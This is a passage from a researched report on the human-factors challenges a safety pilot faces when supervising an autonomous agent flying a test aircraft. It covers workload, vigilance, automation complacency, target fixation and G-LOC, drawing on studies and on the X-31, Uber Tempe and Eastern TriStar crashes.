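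A low workload rating can mean that the test point is easy to follow or that the safety pilot has stopped following it closely. When the agent is flying, the pilot could also interpret the NASA-TLX question about performance as asking about either the agent's flying or their own monitoring. Defense Acquisition Magazine notes that existing pilot rating scales assume a human-centred task, and that nobody has yet developed one for testing aircraft with AI.

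Researchers can measure a pilot's spare capacity during a flight by adding a secondary task, like the button-clicking task Chen and colleagues used to study startle. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task is taking up more of the pilot's capacity. But the secondary task also uses some of that capacity, and it may miss a different kind of overload, since a pilot whose eyes are fully occupied may still respond well to sounds. In a live test near another aircraft, it would be safer to time the pilot's replies to radio calls that the test needs anyway.

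Heart and brain activity can be measured without interrupting the pilot. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to estimate blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which changes as that area works harder. Hamann and colleagues compared it with seven other methods at four levels of difficulty. The best fNIRS signal distinguished every pair of levels except the two easiest. Heart rate rose by about 8 beats per minute from the easiest level to the hardest, but did not reliably separate the two easiest levels or the two hardest. Eye movements and skin temperature did not change significantly with difficulty. The pilots reached only medium workload overall, so the experiment provides little evidence of how these signals behave in saturation.

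Other causes can produce the same signals, since heart rate also responds to g-force, physical effort and fear. Heart data may also miss workload. *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots* cites earlier findings that experienced pilots can feel more loaded without a matching change in the variation between heartbeats. *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions* (Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real training flights, student pilots' heart rates spiked briefly in demanding phases, while their skin's electrical activity and temperature rose steadily across flights as they tired. Heart data would therefore suit a team looking for sudden overload, provided the team could rule out the other causes.

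### The NASA and Sikorsky flight test

Most of this research takes place in simulators. *Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing* (Monk, Fettrow and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few attempts to record pilots' brain and heart activity during real automated flight. Over two weeks in Connecticut, NASA and the helicopter maker Sikorsky flew two modified helicopters towards each other. One acted as an intruder in the other's path, with offsets to keep the encounter safe. Software on the main helicopter detected the conflict and either proposed a route to avoid it or flew the route itself.

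The dataset covers 64 encounters. The pilot flew the avoidance manoeuvre by hand in 18 of them, approved an automated one in 24, and only monitored the flight in 10. In the other 12, the software acted without the pilot's approval. Two research pilots wore an fNIRS sensor, a chest strap for heart rate and breathing, and eye-tracking glasses, and rated their workload on a modified Bedford scale after each encounter.

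Workload ratings ranged from 3 to 7 and averaged 4.5. The level of automation had no significant effect on workload ratings, brain oxygenation or heart rate. Workload ratings for manual and automated encounters differed by about half a point. Heart rate had almost no correlation with the workload ratings. Brain activity tended to be slightly lower when pilots reported more workload, though this could easily be chance.

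Heart rate did rise by about 5 beats per minute during encounters the pilots called rough, and it fell slightly during smooth ones. Pilots also rated the ride as rougher when the software manoeuvred without first requesting approval than when they flew by hand. In a fighter, which manoeuvres much harder, a workload monitor based on heart rate could mostly measure the manoeuvres.

The team obtained heart data for all 64 encounters and workload ratings for 57, but brain data for only 39 and eye-tracking data for only 23. One pilot could not wear the eye-tracker with prescription glasses, and the other found it painful under a helmet until researchers modified it. A bulky flight suit sometimes pulled out the power cord, and a recording unit shut down after the pilot put it in a pocket. The fNIRS sensor slid along the forehead, although *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques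 and metrics for mental workload evaluation* lists tolerance of movement among the method's advantages. Because collecting data on the pilots was a secondary aim, the team did not repeat encounters when a device failed.

The test had too few pilots to show whether supervising is as demanding as flying. The analysis could also have missed short overloads, because Monk and colleagues compared averages, or changes from start to finish, over periods that could exceed two minutes, while the stressful part might last 15 seconds. The pilots also knew in advance what each encounter would involve. A 7 on the original Bedford scale means very little spare capacity, although the team described the workload as manageable.

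The helicopter's safety pilot, whose job was closest to that of an X-62A safety pilot, wore no sensors. This pilot kept ultimate control of the aircraft so that the research pilot could concentrate on the software. *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a light twin-engined aeroplane, including flight at 2 g. One person wore the sensors and did mental tasks while another flew and looked after safety. This arrangement is sensible for an experiment, but it leaves the safety pilot's workload unmeasured.

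### Workload in an autonomous dogfight

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a University of Iowa study that is closer to the safety pilot's situation. Nine pilots monitored an agent controlling their own aircraft in live dogfights while also doing a mission-management task. The researchers recorded workload in real time, along with where the pilots looked and when they disengaged the agent. Unlike a rating at the end of the flight, these recordings can show when a pilot is busy.

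In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a way to reduce pilots' workload. The pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while monitoring an agent that was simulated to be in control. When a system helped them divide their attention between the agent and the other tasks, their workload fell and their task performance improved. This is encouraging evidence that better cockpit design can help pilots supervise an agent while doing other tasks.

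For a safety pilot, though, the more important result would be whether the system helps them catch a failing agent sooner. Smith and Schnell also found that the system increased trust in the autonomy. That is useful if the agent is reliable, but a pilot who trusts it too much may use the spare capacity for something other than watching it.

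## Distraction and lapses of attention while the autonomy flies

Spare capacity helps a safety pilot only if the pilot uses some of it to watch the agent. The pilot may get absorbed in working out why the agent did something odd, lose focus during a long uneventful stretch, or check the agent less often because it has flown well for so long. All three lapses delay the pilot in noticing a failure, but they need different remedies. For instance, a radio call might rouse a bored pilot but could interrupt one who is trying to make sense of a strange turn.

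### Working out what the agent is doing

When an agent turns unexpectedly, the pilot may wonder why it is turning and whether the aircraft is still safe. The pilot can usually judge safety from height, distance and closing speed. The reason for the turn is harder to work out, and trying to do so leaves the pilot less attention for checking the distance to the other aircraft.

Airline crews have similar trouble with much simpler automation. In a 2000 presentation, Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, listed system complexity and poor mental models among the causes. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant 3.3 degrees, which is only about 800 feet per minute at a typical approach speed. Unlike an autopilot, a neural network may have no named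 modes that a crew can check.

People can also misread an aircraft that is doing what they asked. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, had people work with an automated pilot in a simulator at Georgia Tech. Several complained that it did not turn as soon as they told it to. The simulated aircraft could not turn that sharply, but the display showed its route as straight lines, so participants could not tell from the screen that a wide turn was normal. Two participants took the aircraft's behaviour as intentional, for example as a suggestion about what they should do.

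Agbeyibor and colleagues propose drawing the curved path instead. A similar display could help a safety pilot, because seeing where the aircraft will be in a few seconds may show that a turn is safe even if the reason for it is unclear. But none of this evidence measures how long an odd manoeuvre holds a safety pilot's attention.

### When nothing happens for a long time

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could keep a good watch. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. After the first half-hour they missed more skips, and they did not recover during the rest of the session. According to the National Academies Press chapter on vigilance,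 accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of two hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

A half-hour break restored performance completely, and a telephone call after an hour encouraging people to try harder also improved it sharply. Mackworth gave some participants a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone, and told them to be on high alert and expect more skips when it did, but this briefing did not improve their performance.

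*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, treats the telephone call as an interruption. It reports that telling people how well they were doing helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what actually declines. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell a failure from normal behaviour, called sensitivity, from how sure they need to be before they report one. Sensitivity, written d′, is:

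> d′ = z(share of failures reported) − z(share of normal events reported as failures)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The invented figures below show three ways detection could fall from 85% to 70%.

| What has changed | Failures reported | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.7 |
| Observer is more reluctant to report | 70% | 1.5% | 2.7 |
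| Observer is worse at telling failures apart | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Observer pays no attention 18% of the time | 70% | 4% | 2.3 |

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers grew more reluctant to report signals, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they grew less sensitive to them. That same year, Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. This is difficult to rule out because a period of inattention looks like a mixture of the other two effects, as the last row shows. *The vigilance decrement* gives such lapses as one reason to doubt that sensitivity really falls. Another is that many experiments produce very few false alarms. Growing reluctance can then barely reduce them further, so it may look like lost sensitivity.

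A numerical limit agreed by the test team would help a pilot who is reluctant to stop the test. An alert might bring back the attention of one whose mind has wandered. A pilot who has become less sensitive to signals probably needs a rest or more obvious ones.

Fading attention may be less of a problem for X-62A pilots than for radar operators, because they fly the aircraft themselves between test points. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. But the pointer in Mackworth's test skipped 36 times an hour, whereas a safety pilot may go many flights without seeing a failure. Baddeley and Colquhoun found in 1969 that people detected a smaller share of signals when signals were rarer. Shalev notes that researchers can now produce lapses within minutes by making the task harder, though it's unclear whether these lapses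 have the same cause as the slower decline Mackworth observed.

### Out of the loop

A pilot can pay attention throughout and still have a poor grasp of the situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes a specialist's decisions or advises on them, and studied how people coped when it failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People had the most trouble with full automation, less with partial automation, and the least when they did the task by hand.

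Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to look for the relevant facts and compare the options, while someone watching a computer choose can follow along without doing either. When the computer fails, that person has to do both in less time.

One remedy is for the pilot to share the task with the automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation to keep the operator involved. But a test team often wants the agent to fly alone, so the safety pilot cannot share much of the flying without changing the test. Slides from NASA's engineering academy describe a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. They propose making the automation's workings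 more transparent, to support situation awareness without giving up the benefits.

The Georgia Tech study found evidence of this trade-off. Its 28 participants, none of them acting as pilots, classified ships while the automated pilot flew, looking for armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels. The aircraft took damage whenever it was inside the zone around an enemy ship. In the Waypoint version, the aircraft followed a fixed search pattern and the participant had to reroute it around the zones. In the Collision Avoidance version, the software steered around them.

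To do this, the software calculated a margin h for each ship, which was positive outside the zone and zero at its edge. It then chose the command closest to the planned one that satisfied:

> rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The function α(h) is zero at the edge, so the margin can shrink while the aircraft is far away but has to stop shrinking before the aircraft enters the zone.

With few ships, participants took negligible damage in either version. With more and faster ships, damage rose in the Waypoint version but stayed low in most Collision Avoidance runs, although those missions took longer. Results were also more predictable with Collision Avoidance. When there were many ships, the middle half of participants' scores, which combined damage and time on a scale from 0 to 1, spanned 0.057 with Collision Avoidance and 0.163 with Waypoint.

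Situation awareness did not differ between the versions when there were few ships. With many ships, 70.3% of participants passed the awareness question in the Waypoint version and only 44.4% in the Collision Avoidance version. This gap is weak evidence of a difference in awareness because the questions differed, and the Collision Avoidance question may have been harder. In the examples Agbeyibor and colleagues give, Waypoint participants had to count the red targets, with an error of one allowed, while Collision Avoidance participants had to pick the emptiest quarter of the search area. Eye-tracking showed no significant difference in where participants looked, so there is no sign that any drop in awareness came from spending less time looking at the display.

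Sometimes the software could not find a command that kept the aircraft outside every danger zone, and the aircraft flew into one without warning. It took damage unless participants rerouted it themselves. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe failures to reroute as over-reliance, though they also suggest that participants may have been too busy to monitor the flying. The software failed in the most crowded scenarios, where participants had the least attention to spare.

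### Checking less because the agent is reliable

Automation complacency means checking a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. Automation bias is the related habit of letting a computer's output replace one's own judgement. A pilot with this bias may follow a wrong instruction, or do nothing because no alert has sounded.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board summarises related research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. An agent that improves during a test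 programme may therefore become harder to supervise.

Critics of the concept of complacency object that missing a failure does not prove a pilot was complacent. A pilot watching several displays has to look away from each of them some of the time. Suppose the pilot looks at the aircraft's state for half a second every 5 seconds, and a warning sign lasts 2 seconds. Only half of such signs will overlap with a look, so even a pilot who never skips a look will miss the rest. If the pilot relaxes and looks every 10 seconds, the chance of seeing a sign falls to a quarter.

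An investigator needs to know how often the pilot looked and how often would have been enough before calling the pilot complacent, and neither can be inferred from the outcome alone. If a pilot who looked every 5 seconds missed a 2-second warning, disciplining that pilot would not make such a warning easier to catch.

### The X-31 crash

The X-31 was a US-German research jet built to manoeuvre at extreme angles of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its computers used the measured airspeed to calculate how far to move the control surfaces, which have to move further at low speed. On 19 January 1995, ice partly blocked the probe that supplied this measurement. The measured speed was then too low, so the computers moved the surfaces too far and the jet became unstable.

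The team had replaced the original probe with one that had no heater. Merlin and colleagues recount that the pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, saw that the air was moist, switched on what he thought was the probe's heater and asked the test conductor to remind him to turn it off. Later he noticed a reading of 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20 degrees, which was impossible at that power setting. He suspected ice but assumed the heater was working.

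An engineer in the control room pointed this out, but Lang's radio was on another frequency. The test conductor didn't tell him that the heater might not be connected until the pre-landing checks. Seconds later a warning tone sounded and the jet began to pitch violently. Lang ejected and suffered serious back injuries.

Pressing one button could have saved the aircraft by putting the computers into a mode with fixed settings that did not depend on airspeed. Normally a tone and a flashing light prompted the pilot to press it. But the computers detected faulty air data only when two air-data units gave different readings, and both units took their pressure from the same iced probe, so they gave the same wrong airspeed.

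The programme's safety analyses assumed that the computers would catch such a fault. Merlin and colleagues call this automation bias among the engineers and managers. Simulations had shown the aircraft going out of control with bad air data, but the engineers thought that only something like a bird strike could make the data bad, and that the pilot would then have time to press the button.

David Webber's slides in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2024) describe a "low risk" mission, the third flight of the day and the last planned flight of the programme. Webber was taking notes in the control room, sitting between an engineer who knew the heater was disconnected and a test conductor, new to the project, who needed convincing. He says the team had about two minutes to solve the problem. The flight manual had no procedure for pressing the button without an alert.

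According to Webber, about 300 flights had passed since the probe modification, and no pilot remembered that the heater was gone. Merlin and colleagues count about 150 flights with the unheated probe. The crew sometimes refitted the heated probe, which may explain the difference.

Lang was flying the jet himself rather than supervising an agent, but he depended on computers whose inputs he had to judge. He had a plausible explanation for the strange reading and thought he had already dealt with it. A safety pilot who has seen an agent make harmless odd turns could dismiss a dangerous one in the same way. Merlin and colleagues suggest that fatigue and complacency may have contributed, but the missing information about the heater explains much of what Lang did.

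### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator's job was to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
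|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, losing the tracking history each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
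| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages as she takes over | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Uber's engineers had made the software delay hard braking for one second because they worried about false alarms. They relied on the operator to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

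The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about 2 seconds to stop, which left 1.9 seconds to notice the pedestrian and brake. The average helicopter pilot in Chappelow and Smith's cruise test responded faster than that, but at least one in ten pilots did not.

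The NTSB describes the operator's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Its evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that she was bored and broke the rules. She put her phone in the centre console before setting off, and it streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for almost 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came more than 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. A gradual fading of attention does not explain this well. However, she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and that experience may have made using the phone seem safe.

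Uber had made distraction easier. About five months before the collision, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. Managers seldom reviewed recordings from the operator-facing camera, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking during autonomous driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the others.

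After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes would probably have helped in Tempe. The camera would not have helped Lang, who saw the false airspeed, and it might miss a safety pilot who looks at the right display without taking in what it shows.

Some lessons transfer directly to aircraft, because a safety pilot also has to catch rare failures in a system under development and may get no warning if the software has misunderstood the situation. The Tempe operator, who was alone, is more comparable to the pilot of a single-seat Gripen E than to the two-person crew of the X-62A.

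The Tempe operator faced a 39-minute drive on familiar streets, whereas a fighter test point is usually much shorter and more physically demanding. A control room also monitors the flight, and a pilot is unlikely to be streaming television. But the Tempe operator could have avoided the crash by braking, while a safety pilot may have to choose a direction, avoid another aircraft and recover at high speed. A pilot who looks up one second before trouble may therefore have no better chance of preventing an accident than the Tempe operator had.

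### Whether test pilots are immune

These findings may also apply to test pilots, even though they are carefully selected, thoroughly briefed and usually busy. The Georgia Tech participants were students and other local volunteers, and test pilots would probably have managed the flying better, but Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts too. The X-31 case also involved experts. Lang had made 116 flights in the aircraft and had almost 4,800 flight hours, and the control room was full of specialists.

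Briefings help when they supply missing facts. If Lang had known that his probe had no heater, he might have treated the airspeed reading differently. A general warning to stay alert is less promising, because Mackworth's warning about the danger zone had no effect. Uber's operators also had a rule against phones and training that covered jaywalking pedestrians.

Extra work probably protects a safety pilot from boredom, but it also creates the competing tasks that Parasuraman and Manzey associate with complacency. A pilot who is also running through test objectives may stay wide awake and still check a reliable agent too rarely.

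Feedback may work better, since it helped Mackworth's observers. On quiet test points away from other aircraft, a team could insert harmless simulated faults and afterwards tell the pilot how long each one took to notice. The pilot would then have a reason to keep checking even an agent that never fails, and the team could measure reaction times, which was not possible in the 2023 dogfights.

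## Target fixation

A fixated pilot concentrates on one part of the task and neglects the rest. For example, a safety pilot might watch the jet that the agent is closing on so intently that they lose track of altitude. A pilot who was reading a tablet at that moment would instead be distracted, because their attention would have left the task. A driver-facing camera like the one Uber installed after the Tempe crash might catch the distracted pilot, but the fixated pilot would appear to be monitoring well.

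### Fascination among naval aviators

For *The Concept of Aviator's "Vertigo"*, Vinacke (1946) interviewed US Navy aviators about the odd sensations they called vertigo. Most of them put "target-fixation", also known as "fascination", in a separate class. They usually connected it with bombing runs, but also with landing on smooth water, gunnery practice and formation flying, where a pilot might concentrate too hard on the aircraft ahead. Formation flying is the closest of these to a safety pilot's work.

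Seven years later, Clark, Nicholson and Graybiel devoted a study to fascination. They defined it as a failure to respond adequately although "all the necessary cues are present for a proper response" and the pilot knows the correct procedure. The definition covers pilots who never take in the cue as well as those who perceive it but do not act. A pilot who lands with the wheels up while the warning horn sounds could have failed in either way. Fascination also occurs when pilots have very little to do, so it can happen during a quiet test point.

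Interviews cannot establish how common fixation is. The aviators Vinacke interviewed seldom reported experiencing it themselves and more often attributed it to others, especially men who had dived into the ground without trying to pull out. Interviews may undercount fixation because those men could not be interviewed and survivors may not realise what they missed. They may also overcount it, because "target fixation" is a convenient label for any unexplained dive into the ground.

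### A strafing run and a landing-gear light

On 27 November 2006, a US Air Force F-16 hit the ground in Iraq while its pilot was strafing moving vehicles. Air Force investigators attributed the crash to his effort to keep the vehicles in sight and his fixation on them, which led him to start the attack and continue it until he was too low to recover.

A dive leaves little time for target fixation. A jet descending at 30 degrees and 450 knots loses about 380 feet of height every second, and a 5 g pull-up uses roughly 600 feet more. If the pilot starts to pull at 1,500 feet, the jet levels out 900 feet above the ground, but if the pilot stays on the target for another 2.4 seconds, the jet hits the ground. These figures are illustrative and leave out the time the jet needs to build up to 5 g, which makes the real margin smaller.

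The 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar is closer to the safety pilot's situation, because an autopilot was flying. *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (Iani and Wickens, 2004) uses it as an example of what can happen when a crew manages its tasks badly. The aircraft was approaching Miami at night when a light that should have confirmed the nose gear was down failed to come on. The crew set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet over the Everglades and worked on the light. The autopilot then stopped holding altitude, probably because a pilot had pushed against the control column, and the aircraft began a descent too gentle to feel. The NTSB's 1973 report gives the times of these events.

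| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 94 | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft has strayed 250 feet from its set height. Nobody mentions it. |
| 32 | A controller who has just seen a height reading of 900 feet asks how things are coming along. |
| 28 | The crew asks to turn back towards the airport. |
| 7 | The first officer remarks that they did something to the altitude. |
| 5 | He asks whether they are still at 2,000 feet. |
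| 3 | The captain asks what is happening. |

About 100 of the 176 people on board died. The NTSB wrote that the light had distracted the crew. Whether to call it distraction or fixation depends on whether checking the gear counts as part of flying the approach. The crew had more than a minute and a half after the chime, far longer than most test points allow, and spent nearly all of it on a real problem that could have waited.

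### Why attention stays in one place

Psychologists now usually call this attentional tunnelling. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) defines it as keeping attention on one source of information, one explanation or one goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from neglecting the others. That expected harm is roughly the chance of something going wrong elsewhere multiplied by how bad it would be to miss it. For example, a pilot who watches the opponent for eight seconds may be behaving sensibly at 20,000 feet but tunnelling at 2,000.

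The definition includes fixation on an explanation, so a pilot can be fixated without staring at anything. Lang, the X-31 pilot, looked at several relevant readings but kept believing that his probe heater was working. A safety pilot who has decided that the agent is setting up a clever attack may likewise interpret each new sign to fit that theory.

Wickens reviewed evidence that four conditions produce tunnelling: the location of a head-up display (which projects flight data onto glass in front of the pilot), compelling 3-D displays, dealing with faults, and complacency about automation. A safety pilot could encounter all four in one test point. Wickens and Alexander later reviewed experiments in which pilots missed unexpected hazards in their flight path often enough to cause concern, and more often when a compelling 3-D cockpit display drew their attention.

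Target fixation complicates Agbeyibor and colleagues' suggestion to show the safety pilot the agent's planned path. The display may attract more of the pilot's attention than anything else in the cockpit, but it can show only the hazards that the software has detected. If the agent has missed a third aircraft, its planned path may look clear.

Difficulty also narrows attention. *The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing* recorded where pilots with few flight hours looked in a simulator and counted the periods when they watched the runway for more than 10 seconds without checking their instruments. In strong wind, these periods became more frequent and took up more time in total. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since the runway needs more watching in a crosswind.

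People also miss things that are in plain view. In a NASA simulator study by Schutte and others, 60 non-pilots twice flew or monitored the last five minutes of a landing. Each time, something intruded on the runway. On the first landing, 42 of the 60 (70%) missed it, and on the second, half did. The improvement suggests that one surprise makes people somewhat more watchful, though part of it may be due to the two landings using different kinds of intrusion.

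Participants who shared the flying with the automation were significantly more likely to detect the first intrusion than those who flew by hand or only watched. In studies like this one, people rate full automation as the least demanding condition and manual flying as the most, so the best detection came at moderate workload. A safety pilot moves between the two conditions with poorer detection, watching during the test point and flying by hand after taking over. Trained pilots would probably have missed fewer intrusions, but it is hard to guess how many fewer.

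### Alarms that pilots do not hear

An alarm may not break a pilot's fixation, even though the pilot can hear it wherever they are looking. People who are concentrating hard can fail to notice a clearly audible sound, an effect researchers call inattentional deafness.

In one simulator experiment, 14 pilots were landing in wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, when the landing-gear alarm went off. Eight of them did not report hearing it when debriefed. Some may have heard the alarm and forgotten it by then, but seven of the eight also continued a landing they should have abandoned. With so few pilots, the true rate of not reporting the alarm could be from about 30% to 80%.

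*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, by Dehais and colleagues, tested 28 general aviation pilots and reported evidence that pilots can miss an alarm because their attention is elsewhere. Accident analysts have tended to assume instead that pilots who do not respond to an alarm heard it and chose to ignore it, took a deliberate risk or have poor hearing.

Brain recordings support it too. The N100 is an electrical response in the brain that appears about a tenth of a second after a sound, before a person can decide anything about it. *Measuring the Amplitude of the N100 Component to Predict the Occurrence* describes an experiment in which pilots flew approaches in an Airbus A320 simulator while tones played, one in five of which differed from the rest. The N100 response to these different tones was weaker when the pilots' mental load was higher. A weak N100 is hard to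 explain as a decision to ignore the sound, though it does not prove that the pilot missed it.

Conflicting visual and auditory information may have a similar effect. When people supervised a simplified automated landing, their early response to an alarm against landing was again weaker if the display indicated that they should land. A safety pilot could face the same conflict if a height warning sounds while the agent's display looks normal.

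These results limit multiple resource theory, which predicts that listening interferes relatively little with looking. Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues point to growing evidence that vision and hearing draw on a shared capacity for attention. Both views can hold if hearing has some capacity of its own but a demanding visual task can still use up the shared part. *Neural signature of inattentional deafness* examines this possible bottleneck using brain scans of people who flew a simulated air race and pressed a button whenever they heard an alarm. Because they were listening for alarms, they should have noticed them more easily than unexpected sounds.

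### Why a louder alarm may not help

A louder alarm helps pilots who cannot hear it over the engine or whose hearing has suffered from years of noise, but pilots also miss alarms for other reasons. *The cognitive factors of auditory alarms deafness*, a review, notes that pilots stop trusting a system that gives many false alarms, and that harsh sounds add stress, so pilots silence the noise without thinking about what it means. Making the alarm louder would add to that stress and would not restore trust.

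It is less certain whether a fixated pilot will notice a louder sound. A loud enough noise would presumably attract anyone's attention, but it could also startle the pilot just as the recovery has to begin. A fighter cockpit also has many tones already. *Busy and confused* tested 60 participants on a simulated aviation task at three levels of mental load while they listened for one, two or three different tones. Both the load and the number of tones affected how well participants detected the tones. A test team that adds a new sound for each way the agent can fail may therefore make all the sounds easier to miss.

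### What a fixated safety pilot misses

A safety pilot may fixate on something the agent chose, such as the lead aircraft in a formation or the opponent in a dogfight, whereas a pilot attacking a ground target chose both the target and the dive. The aim of the test makes fixation more likely, because the interesting question is usually whether the agent will complete the join-up or win the fight, and watching the altitude does not help answer it.

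The table shows the possible consequences of 10 seconds of fixation at some plausible speeds. Pilots in the landing study watched the runway for at least 10 seconds at a time, though they were far less experienced than a safety pilot.

| What the pilot neglects | Assumed motion | Change in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending turn losing 150 feet per second | 1,500 feet lower |
| Third aircraft | Head-on, both at 300 knots | About 10,000 feet closer |
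| Range boundary | Flying straight towards it at 300 knots | About 5,000 feet closer |

In the formation test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, a safety pilot who fixated on the lead aircraft could break away from it in time and still collide with the photography aircraft.

### Breaking the fixation

One countermeasure is to remove whatever holds the pilot's attention from view. Dehais and colleagues tested this on people supervising a ground robot. When its battery ran low, the robot turned for home by itself, but people tended to keep trying to identify their target. Briefly replacing the view of the target with a message about the battery helped them to switch. This is promising because the automation puzzled the supervisors, as it might a safety pilot. But the method works only on displays, so it couldn't hide an opponent outside the canopy. Software would also have to recognise fixation,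 or it would sometimes blank a display that the pilot needed.

Target fixation is difficult to recognise with an eye-tracker alone, because the situation may require a long look. In *Quantifying the Impact of Spatial Disorientation on Pilot Mental Workload*, Evertsen, Landman and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 14 military helicopter pilots in a motion simulator to measure attentional focus, and gave them arithmetic problems to solve by ear to measure mental workload. Similar measurements could show whether a safety pilot's gaze narrows because the work has become harder or because one thing is holding too much of their attention.

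A call from someone else is simpler, and fighter crews already use "knock it off" to tell everyone to stop manoeuvring. The call can still fail. In *Safety spotlight target fixation*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, a former F-15 pilot recalls being so focused on the targets that only the third call registered, although the first two were clearly audible on the tapes. If the calls had been two seconds apart, the third would have come four seconds after the first, which is as long as the fast wingman takes to use up its 200-foot margin.

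The wording of the call matters too. The Miami controller saw a reading of 900 feet and asked a general question, and the crew answered about their plans. "Check altitude, 900 feet" would have told them where to look. A second crew member in the X-62A can make such a call only if they are not watching the same dogfight, so before take-off the team could assign the person in the front seat to monitor altitude and the range boundary. In a single-seat Gripen E, the control room would have to make the call by radio.

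To counter fixation, a pilot can use a fixed scan, checking height, other aircraft and the boundary in a set order. But the pilot has to remember to keep scanning, and a fixated pilot has already stopped. The scan may work better as prevention, by making long looks less habitual, but none of these experiments tested that on people supervising an agent.

During a close pass, a test team could have the control room ask the pilot for the height every 10 seconds, so the pilot does not have to remember to check it. The pilot has to look to answer, and a late or missing answer gives the control room a reason to stop the test. But the questions add to the pilot's workload, and the same pilot still has to notice the call to stop. Below a certain height, an automatic recovery that needs no reply from the pilot is therefore a better backup.

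## Loss of consciousness under high G

A pilot with G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) cannot respond to radio calls, unlike a fixated pilot, who may respond to a third call. Gz is acceleration along the spine, measured in multiples of gravity. A person sitting still experiences 1 Gz. Higher positive Gz presses the pilot into the seat and drives blood from the head towards the feet.

### Blood pressure at eye level

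The heart has to lift blood about 30 centimetres to reach a seated pilot's eyes. Under G, that column of blood gets heavier and less pressure remains at the top:

> pressure at the eye = pressure at the heart − (density of blood × gravity × height of the eye above the heart × Gz)

Blood has a density of about 1,060 kilograms per cubic metre, so its pressure falls by about 23 millimetres of mercury (mmHg, the usual unit of blood pressure) per G over the 30 centimetres from the heart up to the eyes. In a relaxed person with an average pressure of 100 mmHg at the heart, the pressure at the eyes is 77 mmHg at 1 G, 30 at 3 G and zero at about 4.3 G.

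The calculation treats the pressure at the heart as fixed, but high G changes that too. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how blood collects in the legs and abdomen, so less returns to the heart and each beat pumps less. Reflexes then speed up the heart and tighten the blood vessels. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2009) on a crashed F-22 estimates that these reflexes add about 1 G of tolerance. The F-16's seat also helps by leaning back 30 degrees, which shortens the vertical column by up to 13% and would raise the 4.3 G limit to about 4.9.

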